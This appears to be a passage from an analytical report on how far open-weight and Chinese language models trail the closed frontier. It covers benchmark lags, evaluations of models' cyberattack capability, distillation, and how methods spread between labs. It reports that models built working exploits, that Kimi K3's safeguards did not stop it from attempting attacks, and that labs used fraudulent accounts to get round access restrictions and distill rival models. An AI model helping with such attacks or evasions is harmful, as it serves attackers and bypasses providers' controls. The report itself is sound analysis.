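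CAISI combined the results with a method from educational testing, item response theory, which estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each task together:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

Here p is the probability that a model solves a task, θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. CAISI converts ability to a scale on which 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro has a 50% chance of solving, Opus 4.6 would have a 76% chance and GPT-5.5 a 93% chance.

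The closest match for DeepSeek V4 Pro was GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. DeepSeek's own results had suggested a lag of about two months, with the model level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. A few of CAISI's scores show how both could be right about the tests they chose:

| Test | Questions | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | Public | 97% | 100% |
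| GPQA Diamond (science) | Public | 90% | 96% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | Public | 74% | 81% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | Public | 32% | 71% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | Semi-private | 46% | 79% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | Private | 44% | 78% |

The two models were within seven points of each other on the top three tests and more than 30 points apart on the others. The secrecy of some tests' questions explains only part of this, since the questions in CTF-Archive-Diamond are public and DeepSeek V4 Pro did badly there too. A test can't show much difference between two models that both score above 90%. Leading models now score that high on many of the best-known public tests, so those tests may understate the lag even when nobody has trained on the questions.

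CAISI's estimate of eight months and Epoch's of four are also closer than they seem. Epoch placed Kimi K2.6, released four days before DeepSeek V4 Pro, just above GPT-5, and CAISI placed DeepSeek V4 Pro level with GPT-5. Both therefore put a leading Chinese model of April 2026 near OpenAI's flagship of August 2025. CAISI counted back to GPT-5's release, whereas Epoch counts back to the last day when no model was clearly better than the Chinese one.

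CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found a shorter lag. GLM-5.2, released on June 16, 2026, was similar in overall capability to GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. Z.ai had placed its model between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding, which would make the lag two months at most. On PortBench, however, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Opus 4.8 scored 61%, and CAISI judged GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than even the older Opus 4.6.

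CAISI had already found in 2025 that DeepSeek's earlier models and Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking were behind the leading American models. It compares countries rather than open and closed models, but this probably makes little difference. When the WeirdML team repeated its own analysis with only Chinese open-weight models, the results were almost the same for every period since July 2024.

### Cyberattack skills

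In computer security, the lag gives defenders time to prepare for attacks that open-weight models can't yet carry out. Once an open-weight model is released, its developer can't monitor users or withdraw it. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models' ability to carry out cyberattacks since 2023. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, puts the lag at four to seven months, down from the six to ten months AISI measured for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

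The shorter lag comes from 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption. Each model had five attempts per task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older, at all four difficulty levels. The longer lag comes from simulated company networks, where a model has to plan and carry out a whole attack. One network, "The Last Ones," requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far there as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has far fewer networks than narrow tasks, and because a model may stall from poor planning rather than a lack of hacking skill.

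With AISI's results added, two models released within eight weeks of each other have these lags:

| Basis of comparison | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own claims | About 2 months | At most 2 months (coding only) |
| Artificial Analysis index, from yaroslavvb | 2.2 months | 3.4 months |
| Narrow cyber tasks, from AISI | 5 months | 4 months |
| Overall capability, from CAISI | About 8 months | 6 months |
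| Simulated networks, from AISI | About 7 months or more | Just under 7 months |

The lags might have been shorter if AISI had compared models at equal cost instead of giving them equal limits on how much text they could process. For tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, AISI calculated that GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task, compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28, compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5.

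AISI warned that its result does not predict whether open-weight models will match GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview, two closed models from April 2026 that made some of the largest jumps AISI had seen. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, mostly on building exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw), and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend. If followers stay on their own trend, they will take that much longer to match Mythos Preview.

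Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3, did not reach it. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, which tests building exploits for the code that runs web pages in the Chrome browser, and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 never ran code of its own choosing on the target, the most serious outcome, in any of 41 tasks, while the strongest models did so in 20 on average. In "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models, although it completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts.

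By October, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index. Epoch's Alexander Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that it matched the score the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Epoch and AISI used different tests, so their results cannot show whether the lag changed between July and October.

These lags describe what the models can do, which is not always what the public can get them to do. CAISI and AISI switched off the closed models' outer safeguards before testing their hacking skills, but the public versions have them on. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. An open-weight model six months behind may be more useful to an attacker than a better closed model that refuses. Epoch AI's list of findings, *Open-weight models*, includes a case from October 2026 in which GLM-5.3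 built working exploits, at roughly $1,000 each, from security fixes that Firefox had published but not yet sent to users.

### Whether followers were gaining ground in late 2026

Kimi K3 looked much stronger outside cybersecurity. Moonshot released it as a service on July 16, 2026, and planned to publish the weights by July 27. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's tests of building web pages. It also ranked above Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, in Arena's general text ranking. Kimi K3 may score higher than Fable 5 on SemiAnalysis's benchmarks for AI agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools, but SemiAnalysis's staff still preferred Fable for their daily work.

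SemiAnalysis divides the history of language models into three eras and measures how long open-weight models took to match the first important closed model of each. It concludes that the time has halved with each era. Open-weight models took 8.5 months to match o1-preview, and in the era of agents, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months.

Three eras are not much evidence for a trend, and the halving depends on which models represent them. SemiAnalysis chose Opus 4.5 as the start of the agent era because users found it more reliable, but OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored higher on SemiAnalysis's own tests. GLM-5.2 took six months to pass GPT-5.2, so with that starting point the lag would have fallen from 8.5 months to six, much less than a halving. SemiAnalysis also counted o1-preview as matched in May 2025, by DeepSeek's improved version of R1, rather than in January, by the original. Had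 it used January, the lag would have grown from 4.3 months to 4.8. The WeirdML team, which used many more comparisons, found that the lag had been growing since January 2025.

Measurements from the autumn of 2026 leave the size of the lag uncertain. In September a Mozilla report put open-weight models about four months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The same month Epoch AI found a lag of about seven months on a spatial reasoning test that uses photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. GLM-5.3 had appeared on August 14, two months after GLM-5.2. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai's statement that the new model uses the same base model as its predecessor and that "every gain comes from post-training", the stages that follow pretraining.

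In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* estimated that Chinese labs' lag could grow to nine months. Washington had tightened its rules on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies through data centers elsewhere in Asia, and American developers had made it harder to train models on their models' outputs. On the Artificial Analysis index, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. Part of that gap may come from tests recently added to the index, on which Chinese models do worse. The nine-month figure is also a forecast, and it depends on the new restrictions working.

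About a week later, on December 3, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro only 93 days behind the closed frontier and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. Sebastian Raschka, who writes books on language models, counted how many days open-weight models had taken to reach earlier frontier scores. A three-month lag and an 18-point deficit can both be true if the leading closed models improved sharply in those three months. In that case, because the lag is measured against earlier scores, it would stay short for a while, then lengthen if Moonshot and others took longer than usual to reach the new level.

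### Closed rivals replace one another every few weeks

These lags are all for open-weight models. The developers of closed models are much closer to one another. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, Claude 3 Opus took the top position on the ECI from GPT-4 in February 2024, and the lead then changed hands 17 times through June 2026. The median model held it for about seven weeks.

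The highest scores in Epoch AI's data from May 2026 show roughly how this went over one winter:

| Release date | Leading model | Developer | ECI | Days until a higher score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 18, 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 153.5 | 23 |
| December 11, 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 154.2 | 56 |
| February 5, 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | 155.9 | 14 |
| February 19, 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 156.6 | 14 |
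| March 5, 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 157.7 | 49 |
| April 23, 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 159.4 | — |

In two of these five changes, one OpenAI model replaced another, so a short time in the lead does not always mean that a rival caught up. No model beat the previous leader by more than two points, and the uncertainty intervals are about ten points wide, so some of these changes might disappear if Epoch added a few more benchmarks.

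Release frequency also affects how long a lead lasts. SemiAnalysis calculates that OpenAI and Anthropic together released a new model every 51 days on average in the agent era, compared with every 213 days in the first era and 120 in the second. If several companies are nearly level and each new release is slightly better than the last, the lead will change about as often as someone releases a model. This fits the seven-week figure, which is almost exactly 51 days. GPT-4's year at the top therefore reflects slower releases as well as a larger lead.

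Closed rivals and open-weight models can be compared by computing their lags with the same rule. Meta's Muse Spark, released on April 8, 2026, scored 155.1, a level that closed models had first exceeded 62 days earlier. Claude Opus 4.7 followed on April 16 with 156.2, which Gemini 3.1 Pro had exceeded 56 days earlier. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model released the same month, had a lag of 153 days. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta were within about two months of one another, and the best open-weight model was about three months further behind.

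### Models that are still inside the laboratory

Every lag in this section runs from one release to another. To get the lag between the ends of training, an analyst has to correct for how long each developer waited:

lag between ends of training = lag between releases + leader's delay − follower's delay

SemiAnalysis puts the delay between the end of GPT-4's training and its release at 218 days. For a recent comparison, it assumes that Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, 114 days before the release of Fable. These delays affect how far behind a rival appears to be. If an open-weight model came out four months after the closed model it matches, and its developer had waited one month to release it, a 114-day (3.7-month) delay for the closed model would mean that the open-weight model finished training 6.7 months after the closed one. With GPT-4's delay, the gap would be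 about ten months.

Outsiders know least about the follower's delay before release. If Chinese companies spend less time on safety testing than OpenAI and Anthropic do, which seems plausible, release dates make them look closer than they are. But that difference cannot explain why lags might have shrunk since 2023. If SemiAnalysis's dates are right, the leader's delay has roughly halved since GPT-4, which alone would have lengthened the lag between releases.

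The largest distortion comes from models the public never gets to use. Epoch AI includes a model only if it has enough public benchmark results, and it warns that leading closed developers do not always release their most capable models, for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. Mythos Preview gives an idea of how large this effect could be. AISI observed its jump in hacking skill in April 2026, two months before Fable came out. In CAISI's tests that summer, Mythos Preview scored 57% on ExploitBench, compared with 38% for Opus 4.8 and 21% for Z.ai's GLM-5.2. An analyst who looked only at Anthropic's Opus models would have seen less than half the gap between Anthropic and Z.ai on that test.

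## How methods and capabilities pass between labs

Companies in every industry learn about their rivals' work. In a 1985 study of 100 American firms, the economist Edwin Mansfield measured how quickly this happens. On average, rivals knew about a firm's decision to develop a new product or process within about 12 to 18 months. They generally knew in detail how a new product or process worked within about a year.

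Copying a new product takes longer than learning about it. In an earlier study of 48 new products, Mansfield and two colleagues found that imitators spent on average about 65% as much money as the original developer and took about 70% as long. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* uses citations to estimate a still slower spread, with a typical lag between firms of 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology. But those lags include the time the citing firm takes to do its own work and publish it.

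The four to eight months by which open-weight models trailed in 2026 look very short next to these figures, partly because they are counted from a model's release. Mansfield's 12 to 18 months start when a company decides to develop something, which for a language model is well before anyone outside hears of it. Lags in AI would look less unusual if anyone could count them from that decision.

### Papers and code

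The easiest way to learn a rival's method is to read about it. DeepMind published the Chinchilla result in March 2022, and eleven months later Meta released LLaMA, which it had trained on far more text per parameter than GPT-3. Published code also spreads between labs. Nvidia's Megatron-LM software, first released in 2019, became part of the code for OPT-175B, GPT-NeoX-20B, BLOOM and Jurassic-1-Jumbo. Nvidia had good reason to give the software away because it helps people train models on Nvidia chips.

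A paper usually leaves out the failed experiments and the training text, and it can't replace the engineering skill and chips that Meta needed to copy GPT-3.

Since GPT-3, closed developers have stopped publishing most of what a competitor would want:

| Model | Size and architecture | Training data | Training method | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | Published | Sources and proportions | Published | Withheld |
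| GPT-4 (2023) | Only that it is a transformer | "Public and licensed" | Broad outline | Withheld |
| o1 (2024) | Withheld | Withheld | Broad outline | Withheld |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | Published | Categories and proportions | Published | Released |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | Published | Types and numbers of questions | Published | Released |

OpenAI and Anthropic still publish long reports on what their models can do and how they tested them for danger. Rivals can learn from those reports what to aim for, but little about how to achieve it. Much of the public information about how to train models now comes from developers of open-weight models, although they rarely release the training text itself. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit in Seattle, is an exception and publishes the data and code for its OLMo models.

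Publishing helps a lab recruit, because researchers want credit for their work, and it makes the lab's results easier to believe. Once a model brings in a lot of money, the recruiting benefit may no longer outweigh the harm of helping competitors. Companies that are behind, or that sell something other than access to a model, lose less by being open. The leaders can also learn from what these companies publish. OpenAI and Anthropic can read DeepSeek's papers, but OpenAI hasn't published an equivalent account of o1.

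### Released weights

Anyone who downloads a model's weights gets its abilities immediately and can adapt the model without paying for pretraining. DeepSeek did this in January 2025, when it turned six small models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families into reasoning models. American companies also build on Chinese weights. China's Ministry of Commerce mentioned nearly 200 American startups that had asked Washington not to cut off their access to Chinese open models (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States*, 2026).

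A lab can't learn from a model's weights how to build a better model from scratch. The weights contain neither the training text nor the code, and nobody can yet work out the training method from them. Open weights are also of limited use for catching the leader, because the best open-weight models are already months behind. A small company that starts from one of these models can skip pretraining and still be no closer to the frontier than that model was.

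### Staff who leave

Researchers who change jobs cannot legally take code or data, but they do take knowledge that papers leave out, such as which experiments failed, which problems can wait, and what a healthy training run looks like. California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters, does not enforce contracts that forbid employees from joining a competitor.

Anthropic is the clearest case of capabilities passing from one lab to another. The group that left OpenAI and founded it in 2021 included Tom Brown and Benjamin Mann, the first two names on the GPT-3 paper. Three years later, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus ended GPT-4's lead.

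Arthur Mensch, who had worked on Chinchilla at DeepMind, founded the French company Mistral AI in April 2023 with Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, who had worked on LLaMA at Meta. In September, Mistral released a 7-billion-parameter model that beat the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 in the company's own tests. A year after the founding, its Mixtral 8x22B equaled the June 2023 version of GPT-4 on GPQA Diamond, though that test did not distinguish well between models of the time.

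Neither case shows how much the founders' inside knowledge helped, because both companies also raised large sums, hired skilled people from elsewhere and used published methods. But a startup with no existing code or data could hardly have moved as fast as Mistral did if its founders had been new to the work.

### Knowing that it works

When a developer announces a result, its rivals learn that the result is possible, even if the developer publishes nothing else. This can save them years of argument about whether to fund the work. OpenAI persuaded rivals in this way with GPT-3 and o1.

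News of a lab's project often gets out before the lab announces it. In February 2020, Karen Hao reported in *MIT Technology Review* that OpenAI's next secret project was a system trained on images, text and other data with enormous computing power. This was apparently an early form of DALL-E, the image generator OpenAI announced eleven months later. In July 2024, two months before OpenAI released o1-preview, Reuters reported that the company was working on reasoning under the code name Strawberry. A source compared the project to STaR, a method Stanford researchers had published in 2022, in which a model trains on its own successful chains of reasoning. Readers of the story therefore had the general idea of o1 and a paper to start from.

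Knowing that something works helps only those who can act on it. A university group learned as much from OpenAI's announcement of o1 as Google did, but the group had no large base model to try the idea on.

### Theft

Theft can give rivals information that a company never meant to publish. In 2024 the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Prosecutors accused him of copying more than 500 files, mostly about Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of them work together. Such files would save more effort for a rival building similar chips than for one training its models on Nvidia's.

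OpenAI lost information too. *The New York Times* reported in July 2024 that a hacker had entered the company's internal messaging system in early 2023 and taken details from staff discussions about its technology. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models.

Someone who stole a model's weights would have the whole model, but not the ability to build its successor. The known leaks involved less important models. LLaMA's weights leaked after Meta had shared them with researchers, and in January 2024 an employee of one of Mistral's customers leaked a compressed copy of an older Mistral model. Theft may be more common than these cases suggest, since a victim may not notice it and has reasons to keep quiet if it does.

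### How distillation works

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. A developer sends the teacher a large number of prompts, discards the bad answers, and fine-tunes the student to predict the rest token by token. This fine-tuning uses the same loss as pretraining and differs only in the source of the text.

A developer that has the teacher's weights can do better by copying its probabilities instead of just its words. For each position in the text, the student then minimizes

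L = −Σ q(v) log p(v)

where q(v) is the probability the teacher gives to token v, p(v) is the student's, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. Suppose the teacher continues "The capital of Australia is" with "Canberra" 90% of the time and "Sydney" 8% of the time. A student that sees only text needs dozens of samples to learn those proportions, but one that sees the probabilities gets them from a single example. Customers of a closed model usually receive only the text, so they need more of it.

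The teacher can also help with reinforcement learning by writing practice problems or grading the student's attempts. The student then isn't copying the teacher's answers, so the teacher's ability doesn't strictly limit what the student can learn.

Labs routinely distill their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model, which most closed developers' terms forbid. Mint's *American labs say China's AI tigers are copycats* quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, as saying that China was "in effect, stealing the weights". This is an exaggeration, because a lab that distills a competitor's model gets a sample of the model's behavior but not its weights, its training data or the methods used to build it.

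### Alpaca and the limits of imitation

Stanford's Alpaca made distillation famous in March 2023. Rohan Taori and colleagues began with 175 tasks written by people and used text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3.5, to produce 52,000 instructions with answers for less than $500. They then fine-tuned the smallest LLaMA model, with 7 billion parameters, for three hours on eight rented chips, which cost less than $100. When five of the researchers compared answers without knowing which model had written them, Alpaca won 90 comparisons and text-davinci-003 won 89.

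A few students seemed to have matched an OpenAI product for $600, but two months later *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) showed why that impression was mostly wrong. Arnav Gudibande, Eric Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned models with 1.5 billion to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's answers. Crowd workers rated about 70% of these models' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's, but on tests of knowledge and programming the models had closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT.

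The models trained on ChatGPT's answers had picked up its confident tone and tidy layout but not its knowledge. The raters noticed the style and seldom checked the facts. Using a larger base model helped more than adding ChatGPT answers, which didn't help much. Broad imitation even made the models less accurate on factual questions, perhaps because it trained them to answer confidently even when they lacked the relevant knowledge.

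Gudibande and colleagues found an important exception when they trained a model on a few thousand ChatGPT answers to one kind of factual question. The model became considerably better at answering questions of that kind, so imitation could transfer a narrow skill if the data concentrated on it and the base model was good enough.

### What changed with reasoning models

DeepSeek's small models showed how much further this could go. For each of the six, the company took an existing base model and fine-tuned it on the 800,000 examples it had prepared while training R1. It used no reinforcement learning. As a comparison, it also gave one base model, Qwen's with 32 billion parameters, a long course of reinforcement learning like R1-Zero's and no examples from R1:

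| Test | Qwen-32B after its own reinforcement learning | Qwen-32B trained on R1's outputs | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 47.0 | 72.6 | 79.8 |
| MATH-500 | 91.6 | 94.3 | 97.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 55.0 | 62.1 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench | 40.2 | 57.2 | 65.9 |

On all four tests, the model trained to copy R1 scored higher than the one trained by trial and error, and the gap was wide on the AIME. The copy still scored lower than R1 on every test.

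Part of the difference from 2023 is what the student model is trained on. ChatGPT's short answers gave results without the work behind them, while a chain of thought shows each step, including mistakes and corrections. Base models had also improved a great deal, so the student had already learned most of the mathematics. The training examples were concentrated on problems with checkable answers, so developers could remove examples with wrong answers.

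The amount of data can be tiny. In January 2025 Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues at Stanford and elsewhere fine-tuned the same size of Qwen model on just 1,000 questions, with reasoning generated by Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. With a simple trick to make it reason for longer, their model, s1, scored 56.7% on the AIME, a mathematics contest, above o1-preview's 44.6%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, it scored 59.6%, well below o1-preview's 73.3%.

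A lab distilling a model whose raw chains of thought are hidden can prompt it to write out reasoning for an answer after the fact. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek gave Claude finished answers and asked it to write out the reasoning that might have led to them. Such reasoning may differ from what the model actually did, but the student model can still learn from it.

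### The accusations of 2025 and 2026

Within days of R1's release, OpenAI said it was reviewing evidence that DeepSeek "may have improperly distilled" OpenAI's models. Microsoft's security researchers had noticed people with suspected links to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's service in 2024, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*.

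In a letter to a US House committee on February 12, 2026, OpenAI accused DeepSeek's employees of writing code to get around its access restrictions and collect outputs automatically. OpenAI also said, in a passage quoted in Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*, that Chinese developers had moved beyond copying chains of thought and now combined generated data, large-scale cleaning and reinforcement learning on preferences.

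Eleven days later, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The labs bought access from resellers who ran large networks of accounts and replaced any that Anthropic banned. Some of DeepSeek's prompts had Claude grade answers against written criteria, which is the job of a reward model. Anthropic also reported that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new version of Claude within 24 hours of the model's release. If that is accurate, a lab can start distilling a new model almost immediately.

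Anthropic told US senators in June that Alibaba had used about 25,000 fake accounts for 28.8 million exchanges between April and June, a claim reported in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba illicitly distilled its models*. By September the numbers had grown enormously. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) lists them from Anthropic's report that month, and dividing by the length of each period gives a daily average:

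| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges (at least) | Per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

Alibaba's total is more than five times the figure Anthropic had given the senators for a partly overlapping period. Either the traffic rose steeply in the summer, or Anthropic later traced much more of it to Alibaba.

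In July Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, wrote that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop Kimi K3 and had built an internal platform for switching between methods of access (SiliconANGLE, 2026). On September 8 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distillation. In an advisory quoted by CyberScoop, they called it "the core—not merely a supplement" of Chinese companies' development strategy. On September 30 OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026).

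### The replies

According to a September 2025 news report in *Nature*, DeepSeek told the referees of its R1 paper that the model had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, though its base model had probably absorbed some AI-written text from the web. OpenAI repeated its allegations in February 2026, and DeepSeek had not commented publicly when *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?* (Liu, 2026) appeared.

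In July China's Ministry of Commerce called the accusations baseless and a double standard, and claimed that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, reported for the state-run *Global Times* that in September the ministry's spokesperson described distillation as a common and neutral technique, which is not the same as denying that Chinese companies had used it.

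Some American companies also objected to the campaign against distillation. On July 24 Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face urged policymakers not to confuse distillation, a standard development method, with unauthorized access to data. Caixin Global's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026) also quotes a Chinese compliance specialist who thought American labs were lobbying rather than suing because neither country's law clearly defines distillation. Critics have pointed out that the labs complaining about distillation trained their own models on other people's writing without asking permission.

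### What outsiders could check

Outsiders can check very little of this. Anthropic attributed the accounts using IP addresses, payment patterns and other technical records that only it and its partners hold, and it traced some of the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers. Several accusers reached similar conclusions, which makes the claims somewhat more credible. Google DeepMind also reported attempts to copy its models, without naming anyone. But the American labs compete with the companies they accuse, and their reports aren't fully independent because they shared information with each other and with the government.

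Even perfect records would show only what data a lab collected, not how the lab used it. Moonshot's model offers few clues. When Bloomberg asked OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models for Kimi K3, he said it was "too early" to tell, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is 'Pretty Good,' Won't Confirm Distillation*. OpenAI made its accusation two months later. A model that calls itself ChatGPT, as DeepSeek-V3 sometimes did, may simply have been trained on web pages containing many ChatGPT answers.

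R1 is the case outsiders could examine best, because DeepSeek published its method. According to Caixin Global, the American agencies say DeepSeek had used distillation since late 2024 to generate training data for R1. Lewis Tunstall, a Hugging Face engineer who reviewed the R1 paper, told *Nature* that he couldn't be completely sure DeepSeek had used no OpenAI examples. But other groups' attempts to reproduce the method suggested to him that it worked well enough without them. The agencies may be right that DeepSeek used such data somewhere, for instance to polish R1's writing. R1's reasoning is much less likely to have depended on it, because R1-Zero learned from automatically checked answers and OpenAI never showed users o1's raw chains of thought.

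The release dates limit how much distillation could have contributed to Kimi K3. Moonshot released it about five weeks after Anthropic released Fable 5. That is long enough to collect Fable's answers and fine-tune on them, but not to pretrain a very large model and prepare it for release. If the accusation is true, Moonshot used Fable to improve a model it had already mostly built.

The quantities also suggest that the exchanges would be more useful for later training than for pretraining. If an average exchange contained 2,000 tokens, which is only a guess, MiniMax's 13 million would amount to 26 billion tokens and Alibaba's 151 million to about 300 billion. Even Alibaba's total would be only 2% of the 14.8 trillion tokens used to pretrain DeepSeek-V3. But it would be huge as material for later training, compared with the 800,000 examples DeepSeek used to make R1 and the 1,000 used for s1.

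### How many months distillation saves

There is no convincing estimate of how much time distillation saves. Anthropic wrote that it gives competitors powerful capabilities in "a fraction of the time" and at a fraction of the cost, but did not put a number on either. Just Security, which argues for sanctions, concedes that the benefit of any one campaign is hard to measure from outside. DeepSeek's experiment with Qwen-32B is the cleanest evidence available, but it measures test scores rather than time saved. DeepSeek also owned the teacher model, so it could query the model without limit and see its chains of thought.

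A company that refused to distill would make a useful comparison, and ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, may be one. Its founder, Zhang Yiming, reportedly banned the distillation of rivals' models in 2023 and accepted slower progress as a result (Stan 2026, *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*). But ByteDance also differs from DeepSeek and Moonshot in money, chips and staff, so comparing their models wouldn't isolate the effect of the ban.

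Cutting off the supply would be a better test, and Anthropic began one in 2026. In October it reported early results from new safeguards that cut the data distillers could collect by 90% to 99%, according to EconoTimes. If Chinese labs depended heavily on Claude's answers, their next models should fall further behind. Kratsios made a similar prediction in April, arguing that companies relying on distillation would be building on a fragile foundation. But Washington tightened its rules on renting chips at about the same time, so a longer lag could come from either change. Labs can also keep using data they collected earlier and turn to other teacher models, including each other's open-weight models, to which nobody can cut off access.

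## How much of the difference is compute, shared methods or private methods

A rival that catches up in four months may have bought more chips, read a paper, distilled a competitor's model or invented something, and the lag alone cannot show which. Telling these apart requires scores and training compute for many models. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, collected both for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam questions, to estimate how much of the difference between models came from compute, from methods the whole field shared, and from the developer.

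### The regression

They fitted this equation to the data:

ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β × log₁₀(c) + δₜ + νⱼ + ε

The left side of the equation is the log-odds of y, a model's score after subtracting what random guessing would earn. The log-odds are zero when y is 50% and have no upper limit, so the equation can never predict a score above 100%. On the right, β₀ is a constant and c is the model's training compute, which the researchers calculated with the 6ND rule. The slope β is the gain in log-odds from ten times as much compute.

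The term δₜ has the same value for every model released in the same period, so it represents shared algorithmic progress. The first of the three periods, which ends in September 2023, is the baseline. The term νⱼ has the same value for every model from the same developer, and it is the study's measure of secret sauce. Ten major developers have their own values. The others are divided into three groups by the average compute of their models, and the group with the lowest average is the baseline. The term ε is whatever the other terms leave unexplained about a particular model.

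The estimated slope is 0.789, so ten times the compute would raise a score of 50% to about 69%, or a score of 90% to about 95%.

The slope also converts the other effects into compute. An effect is worth a factor M if multiplying the compute by M would raise the log-odds by the same amount:

M = 10^(effect / 0.789)

A developer in the first period would have needed about 7.5 times as much compute as one in the last period, July 2024 to March 2025, to get the same score. This figure comes from dividing the last period's effect of 0.692 by 0.789, which gives 0.877, and raising 10 to that power. The midpoints of the two periods are about 20 months apart, so the gain is roughly 3.5 times a year. The same calculation for Microsoft, with a developer effect of 1.407, gives 10^1.783, or about 60 times the efficiency of the small developers.

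The effect for the middle period is 0.702, slightly more than for the last one. The estimates are probably too noisy to show what happened over nine months, since the factor of 7.5 could be anything from about 4 to 16 given the standard errors. Taken literally, they would mean that shared progress stopped in mid-2024.

### Compute explains a third of the variation, developers a seventh

Mertens and colleagues divided the variation in scores using a Shapley decomposition. This method adds compute, period and developer to the regression in every possible order and averages how much each one improves the fit. Across all 809 models, compute explains 32% of the variation, developers about 14% and shared progress about 7%. The remaining 47% is specific to individual models. Among the 122 models from the ten major developers, compute explains 45%.

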